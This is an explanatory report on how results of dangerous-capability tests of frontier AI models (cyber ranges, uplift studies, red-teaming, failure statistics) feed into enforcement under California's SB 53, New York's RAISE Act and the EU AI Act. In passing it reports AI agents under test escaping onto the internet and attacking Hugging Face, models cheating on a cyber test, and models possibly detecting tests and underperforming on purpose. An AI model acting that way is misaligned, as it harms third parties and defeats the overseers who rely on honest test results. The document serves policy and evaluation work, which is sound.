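# How technical findings about dangerous AI capabilities reach regulators who are not machine-learning specialists

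## Evaluators, enforcers and the gap between them

Specialists test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The officials who can fine, restrict or sue the companies behind those models are mostly lawyers, supervisors and investigators. Few of them have any training in machine learning, so they depend on someone else's account of what a model can do. They then have to use that account to make a decision under a law, and defend it if the company objects.

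In July 2026, two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test included a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

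An official with a result like this one may have to decide whether the company that built the model broke a law on AI safety. One success in ten may be a lot or a little. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way in, but the official can't tell how much to discount the score for that. The law might forbid releasing such a model without safeguards, or only keeping quiet about it, and the score doesn't show which. A machine-learning specialist could help interpret the score and a lawyer could help interpret the statute, but someone still has to use both interpretations to decide whether the company broke the law.

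### What the tests are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. By that standard, the danger depends on who is using the model and what they already have. Advice on laboratory technique would add little to a state weapons programme but might help a trained biologist working alone a good deal.

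The easiest kind of evaluation to repeat is the task suite, a fixed set of problems that the evaluator scores against known answers. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A cyber range, like the simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked, combines many such tasks into one long operation. Suites make it easy to compare models, but their scores can mislead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that scores rise when developers train towards a test or when a model has already seen the questions.

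In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand, often by trying to persuade it to bypass its safeguards. They find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the results depend on the tester's skill and even mood, so two exercises are hard to compare. CSET adds that people use the term "red-teaming" for several different things.

In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how well each group does. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work itself, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages. The results are compatible because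 writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks. But an official who saw only the first result would think the danger much greater than one who saw only the second.

All these tests depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that the evaluator uses to draw out the most a model can do. AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on the network. They tested the American models with safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide ability. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, because the tester may have stopped too early.

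Developers use the results to decide when a model needs more protection. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. In a safety framework, a developer publishes the risks it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability if it meets either of two definitions. Under the first, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the second, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Both definitions leave room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and what makes an attack new. When OpenAI first reported on its model Astra, it wrote only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical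 level, but it later rated the model Critical.

### Technical findings and legal findings

A technical finding states what a test showed, under stated conditions and with stated uncertainty. Even a very strong finding depends on those conditions. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than the network in the Kimi K3 test and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

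Even a test result this clear comes with conditions. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the figures do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats do not overturn the finding of a large improvement since GPT-5.6 Sol, but they matter a great deal when judging whether releasing the model put a particular company at risk.

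A legal finding is an authority's formal conclusion that the facts satisfy the terms of a law. Usually a company either broke the rule or did not, although the fine can vary with the seriousness of the breach. The authority normally has to give reasons, and the company can appeal, so an official who relies on a test result has to expect the company's lawyers to look for weaknesses in it. Where an enforcer has to sue, its view is only an allegation until a court agrees.

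A dispute over Astra in September 2026 shows how much the two kinds of finding can differ. California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking that law at least three times. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, but the rating was not in itself a breach. Forlini and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised in one document to place each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, but published no tiers for Astra or the two releases before it. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and pointed to the assessments it had published under its other framework. A lawyer could examine whether those assessments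 fulfil the promise by comparing the two documents, without knowing how anyone tests a model.

A result that evaluators consider modest can also matter to an enforcer. One success in ten is low compared with the six or seven in ten that AISI and CAISI recorded for the strongest models on the same network. But if a developer had told its customers that its model could not carry out such an attack at all, one success might be enough to make that statement false.

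### Who tests and who enforces

An evaluator is a person or organization, inside or outside the developer, that tests AI models and reports the results. An enforcer is a public authority that can compel information, order measures, impose fines or sue.

| Body | Role | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Evaluator | Test unreleased models with the fullest access, and advise on release |
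| Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research | Evaluator | Test models with the access a developer grants, and report on the results |
| Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI | Evaluator | Build their own tests and publish results, without power to fine a developer |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Enforcer, and able to test models itself | Demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict a model and fine its provider, the EU's term for a developer |
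| US state attorneys general | Enforcer | Demand documents by subpoena, and sue for penalties and court orders |
| Financial regulators | Enforcer | Examine the firms they supervise and order them to correct failings |
| Consumer regulators | Enforcer | Act against companies that mislead customers about a product |

The outside evaluators specialise in different areas. The nonprofit METR tracks how well models perform on software engineering tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

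The groups at the top of the table have most of the knowledge, while those at the bottom have most of the legal power. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats this split as the law's starting point. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the job of checking. One obvious weakness is that a developer may pick its own benchmark. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared this to having "the answer sheet right in front of you" in a 2024 podcast, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja). He saw tests built by government institutes as a partial remedy, because companies then do not know exactly what will be tested.

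An enforcer can act without running any tests, as California's case against OpenAI shows. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A lawsuit followed in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* the state asks the court for financial penalties and for orders to end the danger. The allegations are unproven and depend largely on what OpenAI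 knew, said and failed to monitor. The state also cites the models' advanced hacking ability, but it does not need a new measurement of that ability to bring the case.

### What officials lack

"Lacking expertise" can mean at least three things, and an official may suffer from one without the others.

Evaluators need officials, even those who cannot design a test, to help decide which harm matters, which user to imagine and what result would be worrying. Jones reported in 2024 that companies and academics "would love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they needed, and that this conversation had hardly begun. The lack of guidance also left developers unsure, when the UK institute showed them a test result, whether the institute expected them to change anything.

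Or the official may be unable to judge a test that someone else designed. AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 41 tasks in which the model has to build a working attack from a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages, but a lay reader might think the score means that the model succeeded about a third of the time. A specialist would first check how often it reached the most severe stage, where the attacker can run any code and take over the target. Kimi K3 never did, while the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

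The skill regulators are least likely to notice they lack is recognizing what a report leaves out. AISI and CAISI disclosed that their network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path for the attacker. Had they left this out, an official who had never seen a cyber range would have had no reason to ask about it. Some omissions are easier to detect. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by comparing OpenAI's promises with what it published. California's lawyers also know that they lack information. They allege that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But if no document mentions a limit on elicitation, comparing documents won't reveal it, and only a reader who knows what a complete report would contain can notice the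 omission.

### From result to decision

The hand-off from evaluator to enforcer has four steps: result, legal element, proof and decision. For example, a law like California's requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, which may promise extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

A test might find that a model broke into a well-defended simulated network in 12 of 12 runs with its safeguards off. The enforcer has to match that finding to a legal element, one of the separate facts that must all be true for there to be a breach. This case has at least four elements: the law must cover the developer, the developer's framework must contain the promise at issue, the model must have crossed the threshold, and the safeguards must have been missing. The test is evidence only about the threshold, so the enforcer needs company records or a different test for the rest.

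The enforcer next asks whether the evidence on each element is convincing enough to meet the legal standard, and whether a court may consider it at all. OpenAI's early phrase about Astra, "cannot rule out", shows why this is a separate step. It is a sensible reason for a developer to take precautions, since waiting for certainty could be dangerous. But it is much weaker evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and a defence lawyer would challenge it.

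Only then can the decision-maker decide whether there was a breach and, if so, what the developer must pay or change. The decision-maker must give written reasons. On appeal, the developer's lawyers can trace those reasons back to the original test and ask whether a result obtained with the safeguards off supports a conclusion about a product sold with them on.

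## What a test result does and does not show

One success is enough to show that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, even if it fails every later attempt. Kimi K3, for example, completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, it may succeed only rarely, or the tester may have given it poor tools or instructions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because someone else may later find a way to make the same model do more.

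When a model fails every attempt in a test, statistics can show how rare a success would have to be for the tester to have missed it, but not whether the tester used the model well.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, and that no attempt affects another. The chance that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To rule out a success rate of p₀ or more, an evaluator needs enough attempts to make an unbroken run of failures unlikely at that rate. Evaluators usually take "unlikely" to mean a chance of 5% or less, which they write as α = 0.05. The number of attempts they need is

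n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 299 attempts would cost about $50,000. Real defenders might notice an intruder long before the last attempt, but an attacker could still find it worth paying for a success rate that looks negligible in a report.

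Many published tests are too small to rule out rates this low. AdvBench, a widely used public collection, has 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful answers to such requests is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a perfect score 59% of the time. A model with a true rate of one in 100,000 would get a perfect score 37% of the time even on a test with 100,000 requests. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

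Kaur also defends clean results against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests or to 0.5%. A clean score on 520 requests strongly favours the lower rate. Even a score with just one harmful answer favours it, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five. Such a score can therefore prove that a model can give a harmful answer and also suggest that it seldom does.

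*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extends the method to tests in which the model succeeds a few times. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, then checks whether k successes in n attempts are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The paper also describes a version in which the evaluator reviews the results as they come in and stops under a rule fixed in advance. This version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the model lacks the ability.

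Testing for many abilities at once also makes a wrong clearance more likely. Each test has a 5% chance of clearing a model that succeeds at exactly the threshold rate. If a model was at the threshold for 20 different abilities, the evaluator would have about a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one of them. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out, divides the 5% by the number of abilities. With 20 abilities and a threshold of 1%, the evaluator then needs 597 attempts with no successes for each ability, instead of 299. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked an ability relied on too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

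### Two results that seem to conflict

Suppose a developer runs a simulated attack 10 times and its model fails every time. An outside evaluator then runs the same attack 20 times, and the model succeeds three times. A lay reader would probably think one of them had made a mistake, or that the developer was hiding something.

Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated as 1 − α^(1/n) with α = 0.05 and n = 10). Three successes in 20 attempts give an estimate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Any rate between 3% and 26% is consistent with both results. If the true rate were 15%, ten attempts would produce no successes about one time in five.

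Fisher's exact test compares the outside evaluator's three successes in 20 attempts with the developer's none in ten. It assumes that the model had the same success rate in both tests. There are 4,060 ways to pick three of the 30 attempts, and in 1,140 of them all three are the outside evaluator's. Chance would therefore give the outside evaluator all three successes about 28% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.28). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they conclude that a difference is real. If the developer had recorded 40 failures instead of ten, the figure would have been about 3%, and an official would have had good reason to ask what the evaluator and developer had done differently.

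A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two success rates are equal, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers running uplift studies are often tempted to report such a finding as good news. It recommends an equivalence test instead, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then have to show that the true difference is smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and they consider most existing uplift studies too small.

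The developer in the example can truthfully report no successes in ten attempts, but it cannot infer from this that its model is incapable of the attack. The outside evaluator's three successes show that the model can carry out the attack under at least one set of conditions. Whether the developer has broken a law depends on what the law requires and what the developer told people.

The conflict can look worse once evaluators turn success rates into grades. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, describes one way to do this. The evaluator sets a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finds the difficulty level at which the model's results cross it. Under that rule, the attack would be beyond the model's level based on the developer's 0%, but within it based on the outside evaluator's 15%. An official who saw only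 the grades would think they contradicted each other. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information, but points out that decision-makers often need one.

### What the numbers leave out

The two results may differ by chance, but the outside evaluator might also have given the model better tools or more time. Barnett and Thiergart describe an early case involving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In its first test, the model exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Repeating the first test thousands of times would have reduced the error due to chance, but it would not have shown what the model could do with better software.

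To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, evaluators need to find more of what a model can do than an attacker would, but they do not have to find everything. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably find more than amateurs would, but perhaps not more than a state would. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), attackers have much the same access to it as the evaluators had.

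Kaur suggests checking elicitation by running the same test on a model known to have the ability. If the test usually detects the ability there, failing to detect it in a new model is stronger evidence that the new model lacks it. According to Kaur, developers often build such reference models but almost never report how well their tests do on them. UK AISI treats low scores as good evidence that a weak model is safe enough, if the evaluator can show that the testing was thorough. It is less confident in that argument as scores approach the threshold for extra safeguards, which is also when an enforcer is most likely to care about the answer.

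The formula for failures assumes independent attempts, which real tests often lack. Many benchmark questions are variations on a few templates, so a model that fails one tends to fail the others. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of 25 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 failed attempts that seemed to rule out a 1% success rate then count as about 88 independent attempts, which rule out only rates of about 3.3% or higher. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one in light of the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count.

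Sometimes it is unclear what the evaluator counted. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that a reader cannot calculate from these figures how often a user would get a harmful answer.

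Test tasks can also differ from the danger they are meant to represent. Nobody can run an experiment to see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example of a substitute, which is to test whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Passing the exam, like writing a protocol, is a different task from doing the laboratory work.

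Even a success can be misleading if the tasks are badly designed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. Models can also cheat. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models obtained information during the attack on Hugging Face that helped them cheat on the cyber test they were taking. Their scores would have been a poor measure of their hacking skill, although the break-in itself was strong evidence of that skill.

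A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Extra attempts give little protection against this, because the model can do badly on every one. Refusals can hide ability too. If a developer reports only tests run with safeguards on, the model can look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around those safeguards.

### What a report should disclose

Governments have started to issue guidance on running automated tests. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft for comment in early 2026, mainly for technical staff, and Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) takes evaluators through the work step by step. An official who receives the finished report instead needs a guide that lists what the report should contain.

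The most detailed reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 items that developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They revised the list after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The items fall into six groups, and each group suggests questions that an official could ask without knowing how to run the test.

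| Group | What the report should include | Questions for a non-specialist to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability; a sample question and answer | Did the evaluator choose those scores before seeing the results? |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions; how the evaluator wrote the marking criteria; who or what did the marking, and how well markers agreed | How many questions were there, and did anyone check the marking? |
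| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; prompts, tools and other techniques | Is this the version on sale, and were its safeguards on? |
| Performance | Average or best scores; number of runs; uncertainty; results under other conditions | How many attempts did the model make, and what success rates fit the result? |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison would not work | Were these experts or students, and did they take the same test as the model? |
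| Interpretation | Overall conclusion; what would have changed it; predictions for the near future; time allowed for review; disagreements | What result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion? |

Scores that "rule out" an ability are particularly useful to a lay reader. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science students score 60%. An evaluator might state in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, since the test is much easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score would be only weak evidence of expert skill, and the evaluator would need to run more tests.

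STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. It applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cyber tests would be fairly easy. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then publicly confirms that it has seen it.

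Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the standard to check three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Seven criteria went unmet for every test in all three reports, including those calling for sample questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete account of what would have changed the developer's conclusions. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

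Some of the gaps could have misled readers about how capable the models were. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better. But OpenAI's version only required the models to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

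Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. More recent surveys still find large gaps, though they cover different kinds of tests:

- Kaur looked at nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the harmful outcomes and the attempts. Without those numbers, nobody can do the calculation that reconciles zero in ten with three in 20.
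- Of 55 papers on testing AI agents, Caban found 26 with no measure of how far graders agreed beyond what chance would produce. Two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention.
- EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a database of published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds, finds that 78% leave out at least one detail of the set-up. The most common omissions are the limit on the length of the model's answers and the settings that control how it chooses its words.

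### What access the evaluator had

An outside evaluator can report only on what the developer let it examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3, partly because the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without explaining in detail what that means.

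| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a non-specialist can check |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including the model's written reasoning; a version without safety training; the option to switch filters off; basic background information; at least 20 working days | Whether the evaluator tested the model without safeguards, and how long it had |
| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus the ability to train the model further and see the probabilities behind its answers; a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | Whether the evaluator used extra training to look for hidden abilities, and how its methods differed from the developer's |
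| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus full access to the model's internal workings; the developer's complete test reports and transcripts; more than 20 working days | Whether the evaluator looked inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, and whether the transcripts support the developer's published results |

The access level matters most when an evaluator reports that it did not find a dangerous ability. Under AL1 the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so it may easily miss something that further training or a look inside the model would reveal. A genuine demonstration of the ability is good evidence at any level. An evaluator cannot always make up for a lack of one kind of access with more of another. A hidden flaw that is easy to find by looking inside the model may be almost impossible to find through prompts, even with complete information about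 how the developer trained the model.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 safely, with legal agreements and controlled connections to the model. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a model with private weights.

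Time is the easiest part of an evaluator's access for an official to check. In 2025 Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo measured low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. In so little time, evaluators can usually run their existing tests but can seldom design new ones to investigate such a concern.

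## Matching a test result to the terms of a law

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI that mainly regulate the developer's conduct. A developer can break them by ignoring its own safety framework, misleading people about the risk, or failing to publish its assessments or report an incident on time. None of the laws bars a developer from releasing a model because of what it can do, so proof that a model can break into a corporate network does not show that anyone broke a law.

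New York nearly had a more direct rule. The first version of its RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. A test result could have been central evidence that a release was illegal. The legislature has since repealed that version and adopted a text much closer to California's. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's legislators also merged their bill's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", according to the California State Assembly's analysis (2025). An enforcer therefore has to connect a test of what a model can do with a definition of how much harm might follow.

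### What the terms mean

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

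- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyber range tests only a small part of the legal standard. If a model breaks into a simulated network of 20 machines, it can carry out at least some attacks without supervision, but the enforcer still needs evidence that such attacks could get past real defenders and cause a billion dollars of damage. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a similar gap in hiring. A system may accurately predict how long employees will stay in a job, but an employer who rejects an applicant as lazy needs separate evidence that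 the system measures diligence.

The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. An uplift study whose comparison group has only the internet is therefore useful to an enforcer, since it comes close to the comparison the law requires. A high score on a biology exam is weaker evidence because the model may only be repeating textbooks.

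California's other main term is "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

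The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, define both terms in almost the same words. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. An enforcer in those two states may have to prove what the developer's staff knew on a particular day. Illinois will not require safety frameworks until 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

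The EU uses broader terms with no minimum number of victims. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must be able to spread at scale, and can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A serious incident can involve a single death. The term covers any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which turns the Act's duties into detailed commitments, names four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation,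 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should include.

| Legal element | Technical evidence that bears on it | Other evidence the enforcer needs |
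|---|---|---|
| The state law covers the developer | Records of the computing power that went into training | The company's annual revenue |
| The risk is catastrophic or systemic | Uplift studies, cyber ranges and other tests of dangerous abilities | Estimates of the harm an attack could do; what was already public |
| The developer's testing was good enough (EU) | Number of attempts, elicitation and access, compared with the best methods available at the time | The test plan and the reasons for it |
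| The developer followed its own framework | Results set against the framework's thresholds; which safeguards were on | The framework's wording; the dates of tests, decisions and release |
| A statement was false or misleading | Results that contradict it, and the range of success rates that fit them | The exact wording and date of the statement |
| The developer acted in good faith and reasonably | Logs of every test run, including unpublished ones | Emails, internal warnings and the reason for the size of the test |
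| The developer had to report an incident, and did so on time | Logs of what the model did, including any deception | Deaths, injuries and losses; when staff learned of the incident |

An enforcer sometimes can't tell which test it needs until someone settles what a developer's safety framework means. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A cyber test is enough to show that the safeguards were required under the Midas Project's reading, but under OpenAI's reading the enforcer also needs a test of how long the model can work on its own.

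### The two tests under California's law

Suppose the developer whose model failed all ten attempts at a simulated attack had published the statement "Our model cannot carry out this attack," and the outside evaluator then recorded three successes in 20 attempts. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so its attorney general might consider suing.

Neither test helps show that the law covers the company. The ban applies to anyone who has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty.

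The statement must also be about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could argue that it was describing one exercise on a small simulated network, which could never cause a billion dollars of damage. This argument would be much weaker if the statement appeared in its transparency report's summary of catastrophic risks, because the developer would itself have treated the exercise as evidence about those risks.

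The outside evaluator's three successes are the most direct evidence on whether the statement was false, because even one success would disprove an unqualified "cannot." The case would be harder if the developer had written "Our model succeeded in none of ten attempts." That sentence is true but could still mislead a reader into thinking the model was incapable of the attack. Adding that ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26% would have made it much less misleading.

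The error must also be material, a term the law does not define. An enforcer could argue that the difference between "cannot" and "sometimes can" is material because attackers can try again. At a true success rate of 15%, ten attempts give about an 80% chance of at least one success. The developer could reply that real defenders would notice the early failures.

Even a false and material statement is lawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The score is poor evidence on either point, because an honest developer could easily get ten failures by chance. An enforcer would learn more from why the developer stopped at ten. The developer might have fixed that number in its test plan, or it might have run 30 attempts and published the ten that looked best. Staff might have warned that ten was too few. Repeating the statement after hearing about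 the three successes would also be far harder to excuse than making it before.

The statement must have been reasonable as well as made in good faith. At Zero Energy prices, running enough attempts to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The developer could fairly say that it had no duty to run the larger test, but it would struggle to explain why it wrote "cannot" after running the smaller one. New York's repealed text prohibited only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, according to the National Law Review, so an honest but careless developer could have escaped liability then but might not under the current laws.

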